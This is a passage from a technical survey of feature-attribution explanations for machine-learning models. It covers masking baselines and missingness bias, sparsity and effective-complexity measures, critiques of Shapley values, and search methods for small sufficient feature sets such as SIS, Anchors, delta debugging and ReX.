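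Errors like this don't cancel out, because they favour particular classes. Sridhar and colleagues call this missingness bias, and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs. If masking pushes a model towards "healthy", healthy scans will tend to get small sufficient sets and scans with tumours large ones, whatever the model does with complete scans. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that some image networks seem to base their predictions on the pattern of the masks rather than on the remaining pixels.

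It also seems impossible to find a replacement that carries no information for the model. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) replaced entire sound clips with zeros, time averages or noise, and ran three classifiers on the results. Two classifiers labeled the all-zero clips "silence" and the third labeled them "music". One classifier labeled 857 of 1,100 averaged clips "mains hum" and 969 of the noise clips "white noise".

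A causal count can be zero for some classes. If a clip's top class is "silence" and the baseline also produces "silence", the smallest sufficient set has no features. This is easy to check by running the model once on a fully masked input.

Hase and colleagues explain more carefully why strange inputs are a problem. They accept that, for a single trained model, replacing the features is undoubtedly what changed the output. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. A model that never saw a mask token while training for its task learned nothing about the token from that training, so its response may depend on accidents such as its random initial weights.

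They used two kinds of language model, BERT and RoBERTa, to test five ways of removing tokens from text. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to decide how two sentences relate logically. For each task they trained ten copies of each model from different random starts, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded the fall in accuracy.

The two best methods were replacing a token with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to it. The better of these beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 percentage points. Replacing a token's internal representation with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token. Averaging the predictions over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

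That last result should make us cautious about using accuracy to measure strangeness. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a review can produce an ordinary sentence and still lower accuracy, because the new word adds false information.

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on masked inputs as well as complete ones. This improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacements, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average. On the sentence-pair task, the best small sets from a random search preserved all of the ordinary model's confidence but lowered the retrained model's by about 15 points. Some small sets may therefore have seemed sufficient for the ordinary model because the masked inputs were unlike its training data. On the other datasets, the random search showed no large difference between the two models.

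Several groups have since built on the idea:

- Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, mask anywhere from none to all of a text in half of each training batch. They then test statistically whether the model's internal activations on a masked text look familiar. The test can detect strangeness, but can't prove that there is none.
- Bassan and colleagues worry that random masking may hide critical features during training. They train a network to output a small sufficient set along with each prediction, and mask everything outside that set.
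- Sridhar and colleagues leave the model alone and fit a simple linear correction to its class scores, so that its answer on a masked input matches its answer on the complete one. This is cheap, and it was often competitive with retraining on medical images, text and tables.

All of these approaches have a drawback for anyone who wants to measure an existing model. Retraining produces a different model, and a count made with corrected scores describes the model together with its correction. If a bank has already used a model to reject someone, a count from a retrained version may not explain that rejection.

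Worst-case sufficiency also involves strange inputs. It covers every combination of allowed values, so a set may need extra features only because of inputs that never occur. A small radius around the original input keeps the inputs familiar, but then the features are hardly being removed.

### How DocXEval picks its baseline

*DocXEval* extends Hase and colleagues' experiment to models that read text, word order, page layout and images together. Each kind of input, or modality, has its own candidate replacements for removed features, including a mask token, a padding token and zeros for text, and an average or a random image for the visual part.

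The procedure tries every combination of candidate baselines across the modalities. For each combination, it replaces a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the feature groups in the test documents and measures the model's performance, repeating this with three random seeds. A candidate's score is the average performance over all combinations that include it, minus the performance on intact documents. The candidate with the smallest average loss in performance becomes the baseline for its modality. For LayoutLMv3, a model that uses all four modalities, the selected baselines were the mask token for text, zeros for location on the page and the average image for the visual part.

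The argument for this rule is that all baselines remove information, so any extra disturbance probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. There is some support for this from García-Peguinho and colleagues, who compared two versions of an audio network, one of which was trained on inputs that included stretches of zeros. Under a zero baseline, that version's outputs were about half as erratic as the other's, while the remaining baselines behaved much the same in both versions. A mask token that appeared in a language model's early training may be a good baseline for the same reason.

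But a baseline can also cause little disturbance because it removes little. In the extreme case, replacing each feature with its own value would rank best without removing anything. The average image may be a milder case. Most of a typical page is blank, and if the average page is pale too, replacing a blank patch with the same patch of the average page hardly changes the input.

The rule also favours small sufficient sets, almost by definition. If a model classifies the original document correctly, it classifies the masked version correctly exactly when the remaining features are sufficient under that baseline. Apart from documents the model originally misclassified, accuracy after random removal is therefore the share of random sets of remaining features that are sufficient.

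Suppose that, with 80% of the features removed, accuracy is 70% under one baseline and 40% under another. A random fifth of the features is sufficient for roughly 70% of documents under the first baseline and 40% under the second. The rule selects the first baseline. A search for the smallest sufficient set will usually find smaller sets under that baseline, though not necessarily for every document. Contrastive sets tend to be larger, because the output is harder to flip with a baseline that rarely disturbs it.

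This matters less for *DocXEval*, whose purpose is to compare explanation methods under the same baseline. A claim that a model needs only 5% of a page is weaker, because the choice of baseline has already lowered that figure. It would be better to measure how strange an altered input is without using the model's output. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) does this for time series by estimating how likely an altered input would be under the distribution of real inputs, and by comparing the distributions of altered and real inputs directly. Such a check could rule out the strangest baselines without favoring those that leave the prediction unchanged.

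Even with a good baseline, the count partly reflects how much masking itself affects a model's output. Kelly and colleagues say that nearly every masked image in their study is unlike the training data, and that set size seems to indicate how robust a model is to such images. A model with small sets may rely on less of the picture, or its output may just be less affected by blank space.

### What to report with a causal count

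Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a fault only when researchers don't say which baseline they used, or present their result as the only correct one. The same goes for the other choices. A report of a causal count should state:

- which count it is, and whether the set is a smallest set or only subset-minimal
- the unit, the number of units in the whole input, and any parts that were off limits
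- the exact replacement values and the stage of processing at which they go in, or the distribution and number of draws, or the range of values covered
- the output that the test looks at, and the threshold for calling it changed
- the model's output on a fully masked input
- any retraining or correction of the model
- the count under at least one other reasonable replacement.

For an image, such a report might read: "Nine of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, keep 'seashell' as the top class when all other patches are set to zero after preprocessing. No proper subset of these nine does so. The unmodified model classifies an all-zero image as 'envelope'. With a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, four patches are enough."

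## Scoring an attribution: effective complexity and sparsity measures

People who already have an attribution usually compute a sparsity measure from its scores. Less often, they compute the effective complexity, which also requires running the model. They rarely search for the features that keep the output from changing.

### Measures that use only the scores

If an attribution gives five features the scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, its nonzero count is four. This count treats a score of 0.5 and a score of 0.0001 alike, so slight noise in the scores can raise it to the number of features in the input.

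Counting only scores above a threshold avoids this, and the DFKI catalogue lists five papers that do so. With a threshold of 0.2, the size of our example is two. A sensible threshold depends on the scale of the scores, so *DocXEval* divides each absolute score by the total and counts the shares above 0.001. This can fail badly for long inputs. If 1,500 features all have the same score, each has a share of about 0.0007 and the count is zero, so the most evenly spread attribution possible gets the best result.

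Entropy needs no threshold. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* also starts from each feature's share of the total absolute score, pᵢ, and defines complexity as

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the five scores above, the terms are 0.35, 0.36, 0.23, 0.23 and 0, and they add up to about 1.17 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Three equal scores would have an entropy of 1.10 and four would have 1.39, so our example counts as slightly more than three features. With n features, entropy ranges from zero to ln n, its value when all the scores are equal.

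The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, runs the other way: a higher value means a sparser attribution. *DocXEval* takes its use for attributions from a 2020 paper by Chalasani and colleagues. If s₁ to sₙ are the absolute scores from smallest to largest, the index is

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) sᵢ / (n Σ sᵢ)

With five features, the weights are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Multiplying these by 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively and adding the products gives 2.4, and dividing by 5 gives 0.48. The highest possible value for five features is 0.8.

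The measures can disagree about which of two attributions is smaller:

| Scores | Nonzero count | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 4 | 1.17 | 0.48 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and six zeros | 4 | 1.17 | 0.74 |

The three equal scores are simpler than the original example by nonzero count and entropy, but less sparse by the Gini index. The last row adds five unused features to the original input. The attribution still uses the same four features, but its Gini index rises from 0.48 to 0.74, so comparing Gini values between inputs of different lengths is risky.

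One can also lower these measures without learning anything new about the model. Bhatt and colleagues' algorithm does this for entropy. It starts with several methods' attributions for one prediction and moves each in small steps towards their average, keeping a step only if the entropy falls. It also works outwards from the average in the same way. The result never has a higher entropy than any of the attributions it started from.

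This procedure is needed because a plain average of attributions can be more complex than the attributions themselves. If one method gives two features the scores −1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1, both attributions have zero entropy. Their average is −0.5 and 0.5, which has the highest possible entropy for two features. The entropy rises even though the model and the number of features that determine its output stay the same.

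### Where the high scores lie

None of these measures depends on where the features are. Ten high-scoring pixels in one corner of an image get the same result as ten scattered across it, although the cluster is probably easier to look at. *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality* (Mesgari, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a spatial measure, MST-C, to tell such cases apart.

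MST-C keeps the 20% of pixels with the highest absolute scores and joins them with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them all. It divides the number of pixels by the tree's length, then by the square root of the area of the smallest convex shape around the pixels. Finally, it multiplies the result by the image's diagonal to put the values on a convenient scale. Higher values mean a more compact heatmap.

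For nine pixels in a 3 by 3 block, the tree has eight links of length 1 and the shape has an area of 4, so the value before the final scaling is 9/8 × 1/2, or 0.56. If we move the same pixels ten times further apart, the tree has length 80, the area is 400, and the value falls to 0.0056. The nonzero count, entropy and Gini index stay the same.

On 250 photographs, Grad-CAM, which produces coarse blobs, had an average MST-C of 265 for one image network and 198 for another. Integrated gradients, which produces speckled heatmaps, averaged 116 and 118. MST-C keeps about 10,000 pixels of every 224 by 224 heatmap, so the score is not a count. It also can't be used to judge whether a heatmap is faithful to the model, because Mesgari and colleagues found no consistent correlation between MST-C and a test of faithfulness. They leave it to future work to test with users whether compact heatmaps are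 easier to read.

### How effective complexity brings in the model

Effective complexity, from *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, uses the scores only to put the features in order. Let v be the input and Mₖ the k features with the largest absolute scores. Let X be a random input that agrees with v on Mₖ and takes random values elsewhere. For a loss ℓ, such as the squared difference between two outputs, and a tolerance ε, the effective complexity is

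k* = the smallest k from 1 to n for which E[ℓ(f(v), f(X))] < ε

To compute it:

1. Rank the features by absolute score.
2. Hold the top feature at its actual value, draw values for all the others, and run the model.
3. Repeat the draws and average the loss.
4. If the average is below the tolerance, stop. Otherwise, hold the next feature in the ranking as well and go back to the draws.

Squaring every score in an attribution leaves its effective complexity unchanged, because the order stays the same, but lowers the entropy of our five scores from 1.17 to 0.80. Swapping the scores of two features may change the effective complexity but doesn't affect the entropy. Effective complexity is always at least 1, even for a model that ignores its input, because k starts at 1.

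The term "effective complexity" is also used for a different measure. Mesgari and colleagues report an effective complexity computed with a software toolkit called Quantus, and two of their heatmaps score 50,172 and 50,176. The images have 50,176 pixels, so these figures look like counts of pixel scores that aren't quite zero. The toolkit probably compares each pixel's score with a small threshold and never runs the model. Readers should check which measure a paper reports.

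### A test on six variables

Nguyen and Martínez tried their measure on a function whose workings they knew:

f(x) = ⅔ e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ sin(x₂) + x₂

The function has six variables between 0 and 1, but x₄ and x₅ do not affect the output. At the chosen input, x₀ to x₃ are 0.24, 0.48, 0.56 and 0.99, and the output is about 1.40.

They compared three attribution methods with random scores. Saliency scores each variable by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that variable. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the variable's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the variable's difference from its baseline value.

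| Scores | Nonzero count | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 4 | 3 |
| Input times gradient | 4 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 6 |

All three real methods have the same nonzero count because each scores exactly the two idle variables as zero. Nguyen and Martínez argue that an effective complexity of three is more faithful because x₂ is negligible here. With x₃ at 0.99, they approximate the last two terms of the function as 0.01x₂.

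That approximation replaces sin(x₂) with x₂, which is accurate only when x₂ is small. As x₂ approaches 1, the two terms together reach about 0.17, not 0.01. They come to 0.03 at the actual input, so changing x₂ alone can raise the output by up to 0.13, or about 9%, which I consider small but not negligible.

Whether x₂ counts therefore depends on the tolerance, which the paper doesn't give for this experiment. We can work out which tolerances would produce the reported results if the loss is the squared difference and each free variable is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The expected loss is then 0.0024 when x₀, x₁ and x₃ are held fixed, and 0.106 when only x₀ and x₁ are. For both saliency and input times gradient, any tolerance between the two gives an effective complexity of three, and a tolerance below 0.0024 gives four.

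Integrated gradients ranks x₀ below x₂ and x₃, so the top three variables are x₁, x₂ and x₃. With x₀ free, the expected loss is 0.51, far above the tolerance, so the procedure has to add x₀ as a fourth variable. The random scores must have put one of the four working variables last, since holding the other five fixed did not bring the loss within the tolerance.

### Why the measure can only overestimate

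Every row of that table uses the same function, input and tolerance, and three variables are enough to meet the tolerance. The score of four for integrated gradients is an overestimate caused by how it ranks the variables.

Effective complexity can exceed the size of the smallest set that passes the test because the procedure tests at most n of the 2ⁿ possible sets, each made by adding the next-ranked feature to the last set. When it stops at k features, those features pass, so the smallest passing set has k features or fewer. The two sizes are equal if the ranking is perfect, but a very poor ranking can make the effective complexity as large as the input. For example, if the unpaid default alone determines the decision on a loan application with ten columns, an attribution that ranks it last could have an effective complexity of ten.

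Effective complexity reflects both the model and the attribution's ranking of features. A large value may mean that the output depends on many features or that the attribution ranked an important feature near the bottom, and we can't distinguish these cases from the value alone.

The upper bound applies only at the same tolerance, with the same loss and the same way of drawing values. Effective complexity can be lower than the size of the smallest set that is sufficient in the worst case, because the average loss can be small even when a few rare values change the output completely.

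The second experiment by Nguyen and Martínez shows how much rankings can differ. They trained a network to sort news excerpts by topic, with 89% accuracy on new texts, and explained its output for one excerpt about men accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea. All three methods gave nonzero scores to 25 words, but the effective complexities were 17 for saliency, 13 for input times gradient and 6 for integrated gradients.

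To check these figures, they kept each method's top words, replaced the rest with random words from the dataset, and ran the network again. The network predicted the same topic for 77% of the altered texts with saliency's 17 words, 75% with input times gradient's 13, and 76% with integrated gradients' 6. Those six included "coup", "equatorial", "guinea" and "breaching".

All three figures are upper bounds on the same quantity, so the lowest is the most informative. At this tolerance, no more than six words are needed, and a different set of three might be enough. "Enough" is also fairly loose here, since about a quarter of the altered texts changed topic.

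Integrated gradients gave the best ranking of the three for the news excerpt and the worst for the six-variable function. One excerpt and one function are too little evidence for choosing a method, but they suggest that it's worth computing effective complexity with several attributions and keeping the smallest result.

### How the measures compare in practice

*DocXEval* tests whether the measures that take less compute could replace effective complexity. It uses Spearman correlation to compare how the measures rank 13 attribution methods across eight document datasets and four models. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

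The three sparsity measures (the count above a threshold, entropy and the Gini index) correlate moderately with one another, at about 0.54 to 0.66. Effective complexity correlates very weakly with entropy and the Gini index, and not at all with the threshold count. The pattern is largely the same for each type of task.

*DocXEval* explains that effective complexity depends on altered inputs, while the other measures use only the explanation itself. I think this is right as far as it goes, but the definitions make the point more exact. A sparsity measure depends on the sizes of the scores, regardless of which features have them, while effective complexity depends on the scores only through the order in which they rank the features. The two can therefore disagree even with perfect measurement.

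But the measurement was imperfect, and noise alone can push a correlation towards zero. *DocXEval* removes features starting with the lowest-ranked, 1% of the groups at a time, and stops when the output has changed too much. Because it uses one fixed baseline, each step relies on a single run, so one unusual masked input can end the procedure early and produce a large effective complexity.

This may happen often, judging by another metric in the same study. That metric is 1 if the output rises at every step as features return to the input, and 0 if it ever falls. It was 0 most of the time, which the researchers put down to small amounts of noise. If the output fluctuates that much, the step at which it first crosses a threshold depends partly on chance.

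Poor rankings may also help explain the weak correlation between effective complexity and entropy. *DocXEval* found that most of the 13 methods performed poorly, especially the basic gradient-based ones. When a method ranks features badly, its effective complexity mostly reflects those mistakes, while its entropy may be high or low. The correlation might be stronger among the few methods that rank features well, but *DocXEval* reports it only for all 13 together.

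Repeating the measurement with a second baseline would help separate these explanations. If effective complexity ranked the methods similarly both times, noise could not be the main reason it disagrees with the sparsity measures.

Low entropy in these experiments is almost no guide to how few features are enough to preserve the output. This also affects the study's overall ranking of methods by complexity, which averages all four measures. Three of them use only the attribution scores and tend to agree, so they can outweigh the one that runs the model.

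### Shapley values and irrelevant features

Effective complexity requires a good ranking of features, and many people would use Shapley values, which come from game theory, to produce it. Two researchers have argued that nobody should use Shapley values to explain a model, because these values can give the highest score to a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction.

Let φ(S) be the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the input v on the features in S. Adding feature i to S changes this average by φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S). The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of these changes over every set S that leaves i out. With n features, a set of size s has the weight s!(n − s − 1)!/n!.

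Marques-Silva and Huang use the earlier decision tree with four yes-or-no features as their example. When all four features are 0, the tree returns 0, and feature 1 is irrelevant to that output. The tree returns 1 for only three of the 16 possible inputs, those where feature 1 is 0 and exactly one other feature is 1.

The Shapley value of feature 1 comes from eight sets:

- With no features held, the average output is 3/16. Holding feature 1 at 0 doubles it to 3/8. This change of 3/16 has a weight of 1/4 and contributes 3/64.
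- For each of the six sets with one or two of the other features, adding feature 1 raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. Each change has a weight of 1/12, so together they contribute 1/8.
- With features 2, 3 and 4 held, the output is always 0, and adding feature 1 contributes nothing.

The total is 11/64, or about 0.1719. The same calculation gives about −0.1198 for each of the other three features. The only irrelevant feature therefore has the largest absolute score.

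The positive sign means that holding feature 1 at 0 tends to raise the output, away from the 0 that the tree returned. Marques-Silva and Huang don't accept this as a defence, because feature 1 plays no part in either keeping the prediction at 0 or changing it.

They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features on all 16 inputs. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranks first, as in the tree.

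These percentages overstate how common the problem is for a single prediction, because a function counts if the problem occurs on just one of its 16 inputs. Out of all 1,048,544 pairs of a function and an input, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% and ranks first in about 0.16%. Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained model, so neither set of percentages is an error rate to expect in practice.

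Counting the nonzero exact Shapley values usually includes irrelevant features in an explanation's size, because an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score in about 75% of the pairs. The count can also miss a relevant feature whose score is exactly zero, but this is less of a concern because it happens in only about 4% of the pairs.

Shapley values can also give a misleading effective complexity. Suppose the loss for the decision tree is the chance that the output differs from 0, every combination of free features is equally likely, and the tolerance is 0.3. The Shapley ranking starts with feature 1, and fixing it leaves a loss of 0.375. Also fixing features 2 and 3 raises the loss to 0.5, and only fixing all four brings it below 0.3. The effective complexity is therefore four, but fixing feature 2 alone would have met the tolerance, with a loss of 0.25.

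### Whether Shapley values answer a different question

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values, and any tools that approximate them, are fundamentally flawed as explanations. The natural reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. In the tree, the four Shapley values divide up the actual output minus the average output, 0 − 3/16 = −3/16, and feature 1 affects that average. Relevance concerns only which features guarantee the output for this input.

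In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) respond to this objection by arguing that an irrelevant feature should have no importance under any measure. They support this with a result about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model's output changes. If an adversarial example changes as few features as possible, every changed feature is relevant.

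The result is correct, but it adds less than it seems to. The features changed in such an input form a smallest contrastive set, and we already know that every feature in a subset-minimal contrastive set is relevant. The result therefore gives no new reason to accept relevance as the right standard for importance.

I think the reply successfully defends the mathematics but not how people use it. A Shapley value correctly measures a feature's average contribution. But a loan applicant who sees a chart of Shapley values will probably take the longest bar as the main reason for the decision, and the tree example shows that this can be wrong even when the values are exact.

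Some of the trouble comes from the choice of output that the Shapley values describe. The same paper has an example with three yes-or-no features and four classes, numbered 0 to 3. The class is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, and otherwise depends on the other two features. For the input 1, 0, 0, only feature 1 is relevant. If we average the class numbers, as the paper's definition does, the Shapley values are about −0.04, −0.17 and −0.29, so the only relevant feature has the score that is smallest in magnitude.

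But class numbers are just labels, so averaging them makes little sense. If we instead score each input 1 when it has the same class as the original and 0 when it doesn't, the Shapley values become 0.5, 0 and 0, which is correct. This correction can't help with the four-feature tree, because with only two classes it just reverses the signs of the Shapley values.

### Scores that give irrelevant features zero

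A more thorough correction is to build the score from sufficient sets. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proposes such a score, computed from a list of all the subset-minimal sufficient sets. A feature's score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

We can also get these properties by keeping Shapley's formula and changing what it averages. Let φ(S) be 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. An irrelevant feature scores zero because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. A relevant feature has a positive score because adding it makes at least one insufficient set sufficient. In the four-feature tree, feature 1 now gets 0 and the other three get 1/3 each.

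The number of these scores that are nonzero equals the number of relevant features. In the earlier function of twenty features, where feature 1 alone guarantees the output, all twenty scores are nonzero. But feature 1 scores 0.95 and the other nineteen share the remaining 0.05, so the entropy is only 0.35, about the same as for 1.4 equal scores. The figure of 1.4 is close to the size of the smallest sufficient set, which is one.

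The entropy of an attribution doesn't always closely reflect the number of features needed to guarantee the output. When three voters decide by majority and all agree, each gets an attribution of 1/3, so the entropy corresponds to three equal features, although any two votes guarantee the result.

All such scores are hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that any version of Shapley values that respects relevance is unlikely to have a fast exact algorithm, even for a class of Boolean circuits where ordinary Shapley values have one. Their own score requires a list of every subset-minimal sufficient set, and with that list one can find the smallest set without computing a score.

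## Searching for a small sufficient set by querying the model

If an attribution ranks the features poorly, it inflates the effective complexity, so it makes sense to search for a small sufficient set directly. Several methods do this by querying the model. Each query runs the model once on an altered input, so these methods usually work even when the model's weights are secret. But except in very small models, queries can't cover every value the other features might take, so most of these methods test masked sufficiency with one fixed baseline.

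### Why a search can stop too early

The simplest search goes through the features in any order. It replaces each one with its baseline, runs the model, and puts the feature back only if the output has changed. For n features, this takes n queries.

If we could test worst-case sufficiency at each step, one pass would leave a subset-minimal set. Adding features to a sufficient set could never make it insufficient, so a feature that we can't remove early in the pass, when the set is large, can't become removable later, when the set is smaller.

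With masking, adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. The smallest example is the exclusive-or function, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two features is 1. At the input (1, 1) it returns 0. With a baseline of 0, holding neither feature gives the input (0, 0), and the output is still 0, so the empty set is sufficient. Holding either feature alone changes the output to 1, and holding both preserves the 0. The simple search can't remove either feature from the full set, so it stops at two features and misses the empty set.

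We call a sufficient set 1-minimal if removing any single feature stops it from being sufficient. The pair is 1-minimal but not subset-minimal, because the empty set, a proper subset, also preserves the output. Under worst-case sufficiency, every 1-minimal set is also subset-minimal, and the answer for this input is two.

The simple search can miss a smaller sufficient set even when that set is not the empty set, which might be considered a degenerate answer. Suppose a model returns "yes" when feature c is 1 and features a and b are equal, and "no" otherwise. For an input of three 1s and a baseline of 0, masking any one feature gives "no", so the search stops at three features. Yet c alone is sufficient, because masking both a and b leaves them equal. The empty set is not sufficient, because masking all three features gives "no".

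Adding pixels to a sufficient set can also change the output of a real image classifier. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a network classifies a photograph as "ladybug", and a small set of its pixels is enough to produce the same class. Adding 10 or 20 more of the original pixels to that set (the paper gives both numbers) changes the class to "eft", a young newt.

The term "1-minimal" comes from Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a work on debugging software. Zeller settles for 1-minimality because checking it takes far fewer tests. For a set of nine features, checking 1-minimality takes nine queries, while checking subset-minimality under masking takes 511, one for each proper subset.

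### Backward selection

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, avoid stopping at the first obstacle by removing every feature before they choose a set. Their method, Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), applies when a score, such as the probability of a class, reaches a threshold τ:

1. Mask each remaining feature in turn, record the score, and restore the feature.
2. Permanently mask the feature whose removal left the score highest.
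3. Repeat these two steps until no features remain.
4. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the features in reverse order until the score reaches τ.

The first round takes n queries, the next takes n − 1, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2. Restoring the features takes no new queries because the search has already recorded those scores. Searching over an image's 196 patches takes 19,306 queries, but searching over its 50,176 pixels would take about 1.26 billion.

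The resulting set is always 1-minimal. Suppose restoration stops at a set S after restoring feature i. The score without i was below τ, or restoration would have stopped sooner. Step 2 removed i from S because this left the highest score, so removing any other feature from S must also bring the score below τ.

Whether the search ends with a subset-minimal set can depend on how it breaks ties. In the model with features a, b and c, masking any one of them gives "no", so if the score is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", all three tie in the first round. If the search masks a first, it masks b next, which brings back the "yes", and it ends with c alone. If it masks c first, it ends with all three features. In practice, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that one network's sets were full of pixels from the bottom border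 of the images, and traced this to how the search broke ties.

The same paper introduces a faster version for large images. At each step, it uses the gradient of the score to estimate the effect of masking each pixel, then masks a batch of k pixels. For an image with n pixels, this takes about n/k gradient computations, or around 500 for 50,176 pixels in batches of 100. The sets are still sufficient, but they may be larger than those from the full search. Someone with access only to the model's outputs can't use this version because they can't compute the gradient.

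Carter, Mueller and colleagues argue that removing features from the full input works better than adding them one at a time to an empty input when features work together. If a model needs both of two words, adding either to a blank text may not change the output, so a forward search has no basis for choosing them. Removing either from the full text changes the output immediately.

SIS returns no set if the fully masked input already reaches τ. In that case, the model makes the same decision for a baseline of average values, and Carter and colleagues think it is hard to say what in the actual input was responsible for it. Reporting a count of zero for such an input would be better than leaving it out of an average.

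### Anchors

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replace the single baseline with random draws. An anchor is a rule that is true of the input and keeps the model's prediction the same in at least a fraction τ of random inputs that satisfy the rule. They set τ to 0.95. For the review "This movie is not bad", which a model classified as positive, the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad". The random inputs keep those two words and replace others with similar words of the same part of speech.

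For tabular data, a condition can be a range. In one anchor for a loan model, a credit score of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan". The rule uses one column but doesn't fix its exact value, so it covers more inputs than a sufficient set of size one.

The search builds rules from the bottom up:

1. Start with an empty rule and form every rule with one condition that is true of the input.
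2. Draw random inputs that satisfy each rule, run the model on them, and estimate the rule's precision, which is how often the prediction stays the same.
3. Keep the ten rules with the highest estimates.
4. Extend each of these by one condition and repeat.
5. Of all the rules that pass the test for precision, return the one with the highest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the largest share of random inputs.

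Keeping ten rules makes a poor early choice less likely to spoil the result. "Bad" alone probably indicates a negative review, so a search that kept only one rule might take many steps before it combined "bad" with "not".

The number of queries varies because the sampling method keeps drawing inputs until it is confident which rules are better, concentrating on the rules that are hardest to separate. It also has to decide whether each candidate's true precision exceeds 95%. By a standard normal approximation, doing this with 95% confidence takes about 200 draws if the true precision is 97%, but about 4,700 if it is 95.5%. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the search can need a very large number of draws in unusual cases, and suggest setting a limit. Their examples took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

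The guarantee is therefore that, with 95% confidence, the rule holds for at least 95% of the draws. This does not ensure that the rule is minimal. As with masking, adding a condition can make a rule worse. The earlier decision tree with four yes-or-no features returns 0 for 13 of its 16 inputs (81%), but adding the condition that feature 1 is 0 lowers this to five of eight (62.5%).

An anchor may also contain more features than the smallest number that would pass, because the search selects rules by coverage, not length. It would return two common conditions that together apply to 30% of people over a single rare one that applies to 1%. Short rules usually have higher coverage, so the difference may often be small, but if the goal is a count, the last step should return the shortest rule instead.

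Predictions near the model's decision boundary tend to have long anchors. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model places a person in the higher of two income groups with a probability of 0.57, and the anchor uses nine of the twelve columns. Almost any change to this input flips the prediction, so the anchor's length mostly reflects how close the decision was.

### Delta debugging

Zeller's algorithm, ddmin, searches for the part of a program's input that makes the program crash. "The program crashes" plays the role of "the output stays the same", and leaving out part of the input plays the role of masking. It saves queries by removing large chunks first:

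1. Split the features into two chunks and test each chunk alone, with everything else removed. If one preserves the output, start again with just that chunk.
2. Otherwise, remove each chunk in turn and test what is left. If the output survives, discard that chunk and continue with the others.
3. If nothing has worked, split the features into twice as many chunks and try again.
4. Stop when every chunk is a single feature and none can go.

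Suppose an input has eight features, and the output stays the same exactly when we hold features 1, 7 and 8 fixed. The search tests each half of the features, then each quarter, and none is enough to preserve the output. It can remove features 3 and 4, and then 5 and 6, without changing the output. It then tests the remaining features one at a time, removes feature 2, and confirms that it can't remove 1, 7 or 8. Zeller counts 19 different tests. Backward selection would take 36, and trying every subset would take 256.

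For n features, the search needs n² + 3n tests in the worst case. It needs at most 2 log₂ n tests if one feature alone determines the output and every set that includes that feature preserves the output. For 196 patches, these bounds are 39,004 and about 15 tests.

Most of the tests may go into removing the last few features. Zeller used ddmin on a million random characters that crashed the Unix program flex. After 494 tests, 2,122 characters remained. Removing one more character took more than 10,000 further tests. Someone who needs only a rough size could stop far earlier, as long as they don't call the result 1-minimal.

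The algorithm assumes that the empty input doesn't produce the behaviour, so it doesn't apply to exclusive-or at (1, 1) with a baseline of 0. In the model with features a, b and c, ddmin finds c because it tests chunks alone as well as removing them. This is an advantage over the simple search only when the small set happens to be one of the chunks.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) applied ddmin to the worked examples in prompts for six language models, which had to turn programming requests into logical formulas. A shortened prompt passed only if the model's formulas matched those from the full prompt on two test cases, and matched again when both were repeated. Testing one shortened prompt could therefore take four runs of the model. The repetition makes a prompt less likely to pass by luck, though two successes are fairly weak evidence when the model's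 output is random.

### ReX

ReX, from Chockler and colleagues, is for images with too many pixels to test one by one. It first estimates which pixels matter and then adds them in that order:

1. Split the image into four rectangles at random.
2. Show every combination of the rectangles, with the rest masked, and record which combinations keep the original class.
3. Give each rectangle a score of 1/m, where m is the size of the smallest subset-minimal combination that includes it and keeps the class. If there is no such combination, the score is 0.
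4. Split the high-scoring rectangles into four again and repeat, until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all have the same score.
5. Spread each piece's score evenly over its pixels.
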